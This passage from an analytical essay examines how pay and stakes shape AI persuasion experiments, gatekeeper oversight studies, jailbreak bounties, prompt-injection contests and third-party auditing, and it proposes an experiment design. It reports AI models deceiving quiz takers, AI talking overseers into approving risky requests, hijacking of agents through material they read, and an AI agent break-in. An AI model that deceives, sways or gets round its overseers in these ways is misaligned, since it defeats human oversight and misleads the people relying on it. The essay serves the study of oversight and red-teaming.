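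The debaters' persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The gap between the debaters and the AI in the same experiment fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The table gives 4.6 because it uses the AI's average over all three experiments.) The debaters' improvement accounts for about half of that drop, so the AI seems to have done slightly worse the second time.

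Limiting the AI's speed and message length made much more difference. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers then made some AI persuaders write about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds. The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), and 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

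A likely explanation is the amount of information. Slowing the AI cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, though the restriction changed both length and speed, so it's unclear which mattered more. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Persuadees were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

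This fits Camerer and Hogarth's account of pay, since a prize can motivate debaters to prepare but can't enable them to write 294 words in a second. The chat software probably widened the gap, because it stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

The result suggests that overseers could take the simple precaution of limiting how much an AI may write when it asks for approval. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters were after coaching. The result also suggests that the AI-box games, played at human typing speed, may understate what a faster writer could do.

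### When a wrong answer costs money

In the opinion experiments, persuadees' pay didn't depend on what they ended up believing, so they had no financial reason to resist a bad argument. Schoenegger and colleagues gave their persuadees one. In February 2025 they recruited 1,242 Americans and randomly assigned them to be persuaders or quiz takers. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Edvard Munch is famous for *The Scream* or for an invented painting called *The Ballet of the Swan*. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the persuader had secret instructions to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

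Everyone received £5. The 50 most persuasive humans won another £10 each, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers among those with a partner.

| Quiz takers' correct answers | Working alone | Human persuader | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 70% | 62% | 55% |

Quiz takers did much worse when Claude misled them than when they worked alone, even though they could win money for correct answers and knew that their partner's advice might not help. But the stake was very small. Averaged over about 700 quiz takers, the 50 bonuses come to roughly 70 pence per person, or 7 pence per question. Because every quiz taker could win a bonus, the experiment can't show whether people with no money at stake would have been easier to fool.

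The persuaders' stakes were modest too, with bonuses averaging about £1.40 each for half an hour's work, whereas the debaters averaged £11 for a single conversation. The quiz is therefore weaker evidence than the debates that AI can persuade better than motivated people, though it better supports the claim that AI can mislead people who want the right answer.

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when arguing for wrong answers than for right ones. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it, compared with 35% when humans did. When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 89% of the time with Claude and 85% with humans, and that gap was no longer significant once the researchers removed the easiest questions. One reason may be that people on their own already chose the right answer 70% of the time, which left less room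 for persuasion to increase right answers than wrong ones.

A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a similar but weaker result. DeepSeek beat the human persuaders at deception but not at truthful persuasion. The human figures came from the earlier experiment, so quiz takers were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a person.

### How the advantage shrank over ten questions

Claude led the human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question, but its lead shrank by about 1 point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points on the tenth. Nearly all of the decline came from deception, with compliance with Claude's false advice falling by 1.6 points per question. Compliance with its true advice did not fall significantly, and compliance with the human persuaders' advice did not fall in either case.

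Quiz takers seem to have become warier after noticing that the AI was wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues looked at cases where someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Overall compliance was 73% before such a case and 60% after. Compliance hardly changed among people who caught a human, which suggests that the drop wasn't just because people who can catch a lie may know more and be harder to persuade anyway.

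It is less clear why people forgave humans more easily. About 91% of Claude's partners thought they were talking to an AI, but so did half of the people talking to a human. Those who made this mistake complied as often as the others with human partners. This suggests that Claude's style put people off, not just the knowledge that it was an AI, though the comparison was small. The latest version of the paper reports that Claude used more repetitive phrasing and more words expressing total certainty, such as "absolutely". Such confidence may help at first but count against the speaker after an obvious mistake.

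### Changing a mind and getting an action

A gatekeeper's opinion does harm only when the gatekeeper acts on it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes, either about a neutral topic or about one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and facial recognition. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

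Talking about the petition increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

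These correlations compare persuasion strategies, not individual people, so a person's opinion may still be related to whether that person signs. The correlations are also imprecise. With only 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. The strategies also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, which makes any correlation hard to detect.

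Telling the AI to fill the conversation with facts about the issue changed opinions more than any other strategy in the second experiment, but it increased signing the least. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an AI that could mix all the strategies. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who did. These supporters already agreed with the petition and only needed a push to act on it.

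An overseer who already wants an AI agent to finish its job might not need a good argument to approve a risky step. A study that asked overseers only whether they found the AI convincing could miss this. It could also overstate the danger by counting people who agreed with the AI but would still have refused to approve the step.

### When giving in costs money

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* used real donations to test a common doubt about persuasion studies, that people will say anything when they have nothing at stake. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, persuadees could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

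Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI's advantage was proportionally larger for money than it had been for opinions. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more. The canvassers had the same high hourly pay and prizes as before.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a smaller effect on donations. Participants in their first experiment were randomly assigned a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, and the AI raised the share they gave away by 4.9 percentage points. However, the AI was usually instructed to get the petition signed, not to increase donations. Among people with the £2 and £4 bonuses, the AI raised donations by 12 pence, or about 4% of the average bonus. The effect on the share given therefore doesn't seem to have fallen sharply with larger bonuses, but £4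 is far too little to predict what people would do with a month's pay.

Google DeepMind's study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a question about public policy, investment or health. One group talked to an AI that had a hidden goal, such as promoting one of two investment funds, and was told not to deceive. Another talked to an AI that had the same kind of goal and was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. The rest read cards that argued for one side.

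Participants then faced two tests. The first was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. In the second, they could donate their own bonus to a campaign group, invest it in line with the strategy they had chosen, or give it up for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers led participants to think the campaign groups, funds and supplements were real, but none of them existed.

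| Action | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Investment: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

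Only the differences for the petition and the invested bonus were statistically significant. Investing was the only monetary choice that could make a participant richer, because the money might double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, the average return would be 17%. The AI had no clear effect on donating or paying for a supplement, which both meant giving up money, although the policy result is compatible with an increase of up to 5 points. The pattern suggests that it's easier to persuade people that an action could make them money than to persuade them to make a sacrifice, but the donations to Save the Children are evidence against treating this as a general rule.

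In the investment task, the AIs also changed people's views more than their actions. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, the share who switched to the promoted fund rose from 35% with the cards to more than 60% with either AI. The share who put their bonus into their chosen strategy rose much less, from 52% to about 61%.

Telling the AI to manipulate people raised the share of its policy messages that contained a manipulative tactic from 9% to 30%, but it made no significant difference to any of the six actions. Counting an AI's manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to predict how many people will do what it wants. Results also differed between countries on every measure, most often between India and the other two countries, so results from London may not apply to a company's reviewers in Hyderabad.

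### An overseer with a job to lose

None of these persuadees risked more than a few pounds, while a professional overseer might lose a career. The difference matters because a person with more to lose needs to be surer before giving in. Let q be an overseer's belief that a request is safe, L the personal loss from approving a dangerous request, and C the personal cost of refusing a safe one. Approving is the better choice when

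q × C > (1 − q) × L

which rearranges to

q > L / (L + C)

In the quiz, a wrong choice cost the same whichever answer was right, so L and C were equal and people did best by choosing the answer they thought more than 50% likely. An AI could change someone's choice by raising their confidence in an answer from 40% to 60%. An overseer who would lose £50,000 by approving something dangerous and £50 by causing a needless delay should approve only if at least 99.9% sure it was safe. Quiz takers who talked to Claude reported average confidence of 79% in their answers, so many of them would presumably have refused approval at those stakes. But nobody paid them to report their confidence accurately, and people with more at stake might have reported it differently.

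This is a reason to think the studies overstate how often a well-motivated overseer would yield, but only if the employer holds the overseer responsible. If the employer notices every delay but traces only one dangerous approval in 1,000 back to the person who made it, the expected loss falls from £50,000 to £50, and the threshold falls back to 50%. An overseer whose manager complains about slow work can even have a reason to approve for fear of losing the job.

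High stakes also give little protection against a lie about which choice is safe. The quiz takers wanted the right answer, but Claude still talked them out of it. An overseer who wants to keep the job may likewise approve a dangerous command because the AI has made it look responsible. The students in Nairobi thought for longer when a month's income was at stake, but they did not reason any better on most problems.

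An overseer who knows the AI well may be harder to fool. AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the policy in question (5.4 points compared with 7.0), and quiz takers learned to discount Claude's false advice. But their compliance with its true advice didn't significantly decline, so familiarity alone may not make people cautious. Claude was also lying on about half of the questions, and some were easy enough for people to catch the lie. Another AI could be honest for months and lie once, about something the overseer couldn't check. None of the four studies tested a working relationship that long, and their human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade.

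Another common objection is that participants were paid to read what the AI wrote, whereas few voters would sit and read a political chatbot's arguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation in a survey. The two conditions also differed in secrecy and in how directly the AI could make its case, so attention may explain only part of the gap. The objection is weaker for oversight than for politics because overseers, like the survey participants, are paid to read what the AI writes.

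The objection that people were persuaded to take only small actions is stronger. Signing a petition or giving away 20 pence breaks no rule and harms nobody, and many people would be glad to have done it. The best reply is that AI's advantage persisted when the money was real, and even grew in the contest with the canvassers. That makes it less likely that people were just being polite, but it doesn't show what would happen if much more were at stake. The Spanish students pledged a much smaller share of a large prize to charity than of a small one, and Holt and Laury's participants behaved very differently once the real prizes were large.

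Persuasion can fade with time, but that would help an overseer only if the decision could wait or be undone. When the researchers contacted persuadees in the opinion experiments again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Fading would protect a voter who changes back before an election, but not an overseer who has already approved the deletion of a database.

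## Red-team studies with paid and volunteer testers

In red-team studies, people try to get past an AI system's safeguards, and a developer may treat their failure as evidence that the system is safe to release. But that failure is weak evidence unless the testers had the skill to succeed and a reason to keep trying.

### What each kind of pay rewards

| Testers | Usual pay | What the pay rewards | What it tends to leave unsearched |
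| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | By the hour or task | Many quick attempts | Faults that take expertise to find |
| Visitors to a public event | Nothing, or prizes for a few | Whatever works within the session | Attacks that take days |
| Contest entrants | Prizes for totals, speed and first successes | Many small finds, speed, some novelty | Slow work on the hardest targets |
| Bounty hunters | A reward for success only | One severe find | Minor faults, and anything unlikely to repay the time |
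| Staff | Salary | Whatever their managers value | Faults that nobody in the company has thought of |
| Contracted outside evaluators | A fee, or just access | Completing the agreed tests and being invited back | Anything outside the agreement |

The same tester may look for different faults under different payment rules. Suppose a tester has 40 hours and can either find two minor faults an hour or spend all the time looking for a severe fault, with a 2% chance of finding it. In a contest that pays $5 for any fault, the tester would earn $400 from minor faults but an expected 10 cents from looking for the severe one. If a bounty instead paid $15,000 for the severe fault and nothing for the rest, the expected payment for that search would be $300.

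### Crowdworkers in 2022 and the public events that followed

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 US crowdworkers tried to make early Anthropic chatbots say harmful things. Most came from Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, while 17 came from the freelance site Upwork and earned $20 an hour. Nobody earned more for succeeding. The Mechanical Turk workers could raise their income only by finishing more sets, and some did so by repeatedly filling in the same template with different words.

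About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. That is around 620 attacks each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. One way to express this is the effective number of testers,

1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is tester i's share of all the attempts. If everyone contributes equally, this is just the number of people. Here it is at most about 77, so the study relied on far fewer people than its headcount suggests. The workers also differed in skill, and some were much better than others at getting harmful answers.

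This unevenness matters less for comparing models than for finding all of a model's faults. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, and their main comparisons held up when they controlled for the most prolific and most able workers. But none of the workers tried to get the models to write harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. Anthropic's own staff also found successful types of attack that the crowdworkers had missed.

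Success was also hard to judge. The workers rated their own attacks, and they rated about 35% as successful. When other people reviewed a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement on whether the attack had succeeded was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Workers who asked about weapons or drugs may not have known whether the answers were right.

The workers told the researchers that they enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI less harmful, so money was not their only motive. A small bonus for success might have weakened these other motives, an effect known as crowding out, but nobody tested this.

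In August 2023, more than 2,000 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention, attacked chatbots from several developers in 50-minute sessions and scored points for completing challenges. Sessions this short favour attacks that work quickly. People who attend a hacker convention are also unusually interested in breaking things, which helps them find faults but makes them a poor sample of ordinary users.

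Later organisers recruited more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an online exercise in late 2024 for the US standards agency NIST, open to any US resident. The 457 people who enrolled tried to produce as many violations as possible from three models. The paper also covers a challenge organised from Singapore that looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. A broad mix of testers seems most valuable for faults like these, because a developer's staff could easily miss an insult in a language they don't speak.

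### Contests that pay for many successes

Prize contests attract more effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in March and April 2025 in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 AI models in 44 simulated settings. Gray Swan (2025), the security company that ran the contest, counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes. The prizes totaled $171,800, less than $3 per success, and rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a target.

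OpenAI's o3 was added late, after the testers had practised for weeks and built up a stock of attacks that worked on other models. The organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later Gray Swan contest with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack an agent through material it reads, such as an email or web page, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a US government account of the contest, notes that testers hijacked each of the 13 models at least once.

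The contest was well designed for comparing models because each tester saw them under randomly assigned false names, which kept a company's reputation from attracting or discouraging attacks. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages are shares of attempts, and a real attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The percentages also depend on who took part. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled testers disproportionately influenced the results, and beginners' hopeless attempts would have lowered the rates. On the other hand, testers knew more about the agent's task than a real attacker usually would.

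Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The best tester on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, so formal qualifications may be a poor guide to who will succeed. If the pool shrinks, a falling success rate from one contest to the next could mean that the models have improved or that the best testers have left.

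Gray Swan's October 2026 contest, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, offered $300,000 in prizes. That was more than seven times the prize pool of the earlier contest with 464 testers. Bigger prizes may bring skilled people back, but they make it harder to compare the new results with the old ones.

### Bounties that pay only for a severe find

Bounty programmes usually pay testers only if they find something. AI developers have used them mainly to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month programme in which 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a protected version of Claude. Testers were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal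 jailbreak. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless questions, which may account for some of its strength.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week and challenged participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

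Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day of the demo, and all four successes came after that. But by then the testers had also had more time to practise. Because Anthropic offered the prizes to everyone at once, we can't tell from the demo whether the money made the difference.

| Programme | Testers and effort | Reward | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray Swan contest, 2025 | Almost 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 in total | About 62,000 successes |
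| Dziemian and colleagues' contest | 464 people, 271,588 attempts | $40,000 in total | 8,648 successes |
| Anthropic's first bounty | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public demo | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid | Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's next version, 2026 | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | Not stated | One high-risk flaw, no universal jailbreak |
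| OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025–26 | Vetted applicants, number not stated | $25,000, later $50,000 | Not stated |

Rewards have risen since the first of these programmes. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered the same amount for five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent.

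Testers in OpenAI's biology programmes have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the announcements don't say how many people took part or whether anyone won. Secrecy is sensible when a success could help someone make a weapon, but outsiders can't use the programmes as evidence of safety because they can't tell whether many experts tried and failed or only a few made little effort.

Paying only for success doesn't stop people from submitting bad reports if those reports take little effort to write. GitHub, the code-hosting company, split its bounty for security flaws into a public and a private scheme after receiving many AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. A private scheme saves reviewers time but could exclude talented people from other professions, such as law.

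### What it means when 183 testers fail

A null result, in which every tester fails, does contain some information. Suppose that the testers work independently and that each has the same chance q of success. The chance that all 183 fail is (1 − q)¹⁸³. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that would make such a complete failure only 5% likely:

(1 − q)¹⁸³ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is about −q. Therefore

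q ≈ 3/183 ≈ 1.6%

Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n failures and no successes, the upper bound is about 3/n.

An upper bound of 1.6% on each tester's chance of success is compatible with a later jailbreak. If the true chance were 1.6%, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of 339 similar testers would succeed. In the public demo, one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, there would have been a 58% chance that all 183 earlier testers would fail. The systems and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but the later success is no reason to think the first null result was a mistake.

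Counting hours instead of people, no successes in 3,000 hours gives an upper bound of about 0.1% per hour. The testers averaged roughly 16 hours each, but a team of five working full time for eight weeks would put in 1,600 hours. At 0.1% per hour, its chance of success would be about 80%, so the null result doesn't rule out that a small, patient team would probably succeed. This calculation treats every hour as equally productive, and a team that learns as it goes might do better. Anthropic found no universal jailbreak of its next version in more than 1,700 hours, which gives a weaker upper bound of about 0.18% per hour.

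The assumption that testers are similar may be the least realistic. If one person in 500 has a rare skill that gives them a 50% chance of breaking the system, and everyone else has no chance, the average chance is 0.1%. There is then an 83% chance that 183 randomly chosen testers would all fail. The bound of 1.6% would be correct for the average tester but far too low for the person with the skill. A government or criminal group can look for that person instead of choosing attackers at random from people who enter bounties. It can also train them and pay them a salary whether or not the work succeeds.

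Testers aren't fully independent either, because they learn from the same published attacks and may overlook the same things. If the 183 testers provided only as much information as 40 independent ones, the upper bound would rise to about 7%.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model. FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, but the testers did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A dollar estimate is easier to compare with an attacker's budget than a count of failed testers. When a model does not break, however, the testers can report only that breaking it would cost more than they spent, and a better tester might have done it for less.

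### Why the best testers may stay at home

The null result in Anthropic's first bounty covers only the people who took part. Anthropic invited 405 people, and fewer than half of them were active. By the selection formula, the result is biased if the most able people were less likely to join.

A tester who cares only about money should enter a bounty if

π × B > h × w

where π is the tester's chance of winning, B is the reward, h is the number of hours the attempt would take and w is what an hour of the tester's time is worth. For the average tester in Anthropic's first bounty, even a 1.6% chance of $15,000 would have been worth only $240, or about $15 an hour for 16 hours. Anthropic's crowdworkers could earn that much in 2022 without succeeding at anything.

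For an expert whose time is worth $200 an hour, an attempt that takes 100 hours costs $20,000. A $15,000 reward would not cover that even if the expert were certain to win. At $25,000, entering is worthwhile only with at least an 80% chance of winning, and at $50,000 with at least a 40% chance. If only the first success earns the full reward, as in OpenAI's earlier programmes, the expert also has to consider the chance that someone else will succeed first.

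A person who has already found a jailbreak faces a different choice, because they have already spent the time. They should hand it over if the reward exceeds what they could gain by using it another way. An academic might prefer to publish it, which a confidentiality agreement would prevent. A criminal might want to use or sell it.

People with the right skills may also be able to earn more by looking for other kinds of flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI will now pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional flaw in its ordinary computer security, more than three times its reward for a universal biology jailbreak. The two kinds of work need different skills, so the higher reward may not draw many people away from jailbreak testing.

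Testers have motives other than money. The crowdworkers wanted to make AI safer, and Gray Swan's best testers can win status and invitations to further work. So a low reward is a reason to suspect that experts stayed away, but doesn't prove it. A developer could find out by asking the people who declined.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Professional evaluators get paid whether or not they find a fault, so a low bounty shouldn't keep them away. But their clients may prefer not to hear about faults. An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence of how much this matters.

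Factories in Gujarat, India, that are likely to pollute heavily have to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Under the normal rules, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although doing one properly cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements. On paper, an auditor could lose its licence for false reports and couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

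The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
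- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, engineers took independent readings at both groups of factories, so Duflo and colleagues could compare them with the auditors' readings.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
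| --- | --- | --- |
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the old one, auditors tended to report readings just below the limit for dirty factories, which would attract little attention. For one air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell in the narrow range just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

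Better auditors choosing to join the new system can't explain the whole effect. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new one. These auditors knew how to measure pollution correctly, but whether they reported it depended on the terms of the job.

The factories also cut their pollution under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. They probably expected that the regulator would now learn how much they really polluted.

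The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that pay had a separate effect, but Duflo and colleagues didn't assign that change at random. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a flat fee from a central fund achieves little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor.

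### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

AI developers control access to their unreleased models and often choose who tests them. An outside evaluator that publishes an embarrassing result may worry about being left out next time, even if it takes no money from the developer. Contests have similar but weaker ties to developers. Developers helped pay for both Gray Swan contests and helped design the scenarios in the second, and employees of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic co-authored the paper about it. The random names make it unlikely that sponsorship influenced the attacks, but sponsors could still have influenced which faults the testers looked for.

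The effect may not be the same size in AI evaluation as it was in Gujarat. Everyone involved in Gujarat already thought the audits were unreliable, and the price of an audit was too low to cover honest work. AI evaluators often publish under their own names and would lose credibility if others found serious faults they had missed.

An AI evaluation is also harder to check than a pollution reading. Two engineers who measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar numbers. If a second red team breaks a model that the first could not, the first team may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky. It would therefore be difficult to pay red teams for accuracy, although a second team could at least repeat the attacks that the first one reported.

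Some of the other reforms would be easier to copy. An independent body could assign evaluators at random from a qualified list and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Developers would have to give access to whichever evaluator was assigned, because an evaluator they could refuse would have nearly as much reason to please them as before. Finding enough qualified teams could also be hard. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and random assignment makes it harder to match a biology specialist with a model that needs one.

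Evaluators also depend on a developer's employees, who know where to look and what the records mean. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, written for the Associated Press. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job.

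The public statements don't establish which account is right. METR had already published a detailed report on the break-in, so findings don't always stay private when a developer invites an outside evaluator. The three researchers also said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Even if OpenAI's account of the dismissals is correct, employees who become unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator will probably tell it less.

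## Designing and reporting an experiment that separates the three effects

None of the oversight studies described so far randomly varied stakes, relationships and recruitment in the same experiment. A researcher who did so could measure each effect separately and find out whether one changes another. The design below is for a gatekeeping study, but most of it would also work for persuasion and red-team studies. The sums of money and yielding rates are invented.

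### The task and the stakes

The participant reviews an AI agent's requests under written rules. The rules permit most requests. In the last session, the agent makes one request that the rules forbid and argues for it in a chat for up to 30 minutes. Approving that request counts as yielding. Forbidden requests should be about as rare as they would be at work, because their frequency affects how suspicious a good reviewer should be.

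Every participant receives a flat fee of $60. A computer then randomly assigns each one an offer of no bonus, a $20 bonus or a $1,000 bonus. Participants earn the bonus by refusing the forbidden request and approving nearly all the permitted ones, so they can't earn it by refusing everything. The design includes the $20 bonus because a small payment sometimes works worse than none.

When the researcher explains the bonus, participants should say how much they would mind losing it and whether they expect to receive it. Nobody recorded this for Yudkowsky's AI-box games. After the last session, participants should also say privately whether they thought the forbidden request was justified.

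### Contact with the agent, and friends who can't be assigned

Before the final session, all participants attend four shorter sessions over two weeks. Half of them, chosen at random, work with the agent that will later make the forbidden request. The other half work with a different agent and first meet the requesting agent in the final session. If this second group skipped the early sessions, they would have less practice at the task, which could explain any difference in yielding to the request. Unreliable people would also be more likely to drop out of the group with more sessions.

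Researchers can assign contact at random, but not existing friendships. Gatekeepers who happen to bring a friend may differ from those who come alone, as in the Harvard trust game, so comparing the two groups could mix the effect of friendship with those differences. One way to avoid this is to require everyone to bring a friend and then assign partners at random.

Suppose 392 pairs of friends sign up for a version in which a human argues for the forbidden request. The computer randomly makes one friend in each pair the gatekeeper and the other the persuader. It keeps 196 pairs together and swaps the persuaders among the other 196, so that those gatekeepers each face somebody else's friend. Both groups then contain the same kinds of people, so if the difference in how often their gatekeepers yield is too large to be chance, it must come from facing a friend.

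The result would apply only to people who have a friend willing to come, and a friend may have more influence than a colleague. Friends could also agree to split their winnings, which would leave the gatekeeper with almost nothing at stake if the persuader earned $1,000 for succeeding and the gatekeeper earned $1,000 for refusing. The persuader's reward should therefore be much smaller than the gatekeeper's.

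### Separating the invitation from the pay

A $1,000 bonus can make participants more careful, but advertising it can also attract different participants. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Observing Unobservables*, solved the same problem for loans, where a high interest rate may attract borrowers who were always likely to default and may give any borrower more reason to default.

Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that sent about 58,000 former clients a letter offering a randomly chosen interest rate. Some applicants then received a lower rate, which the computer revealed only after the loan officer had decided how much to lend. To isolate the effect of the incentive, the researchers compared borrowers who had accepted the same rate but received different ones. They measured selection by comparing borrowers who received the same rate after accepting different offers. They found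 strong evidence for an incentive effect, which accounted for perhaps 13% to 21% of defaults, and weaker evidence for selection.

The gatekeeping version needs three groups:

| Group | Pay named in the invitation | Pay given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $60 | $60 |
| B | $60 | $60 and a possible $1,000 |
| C | $60 and a possible $1,000 | $60 and a possible $1,000 |

Suppose 20% of group A yield, 12% of group B and 9% of group C. A and B answered the same invitation, so the 8-point difference is due to motivation. B and C had the same pay, so the 3-point difference is due to recruitment. Researchers who paid people exactly what they had advertised could compare only A with C, and couldn't tell how much of the 11-point difference was due to motivation and how much to recruitment.

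B and C may differ because the larger offer attracts people who are naturally firmer, or because it attracts people who already plan to try harder for the money. Karlan and Zinman point out that their design can't separate these causes when incentives also affect behaviour.

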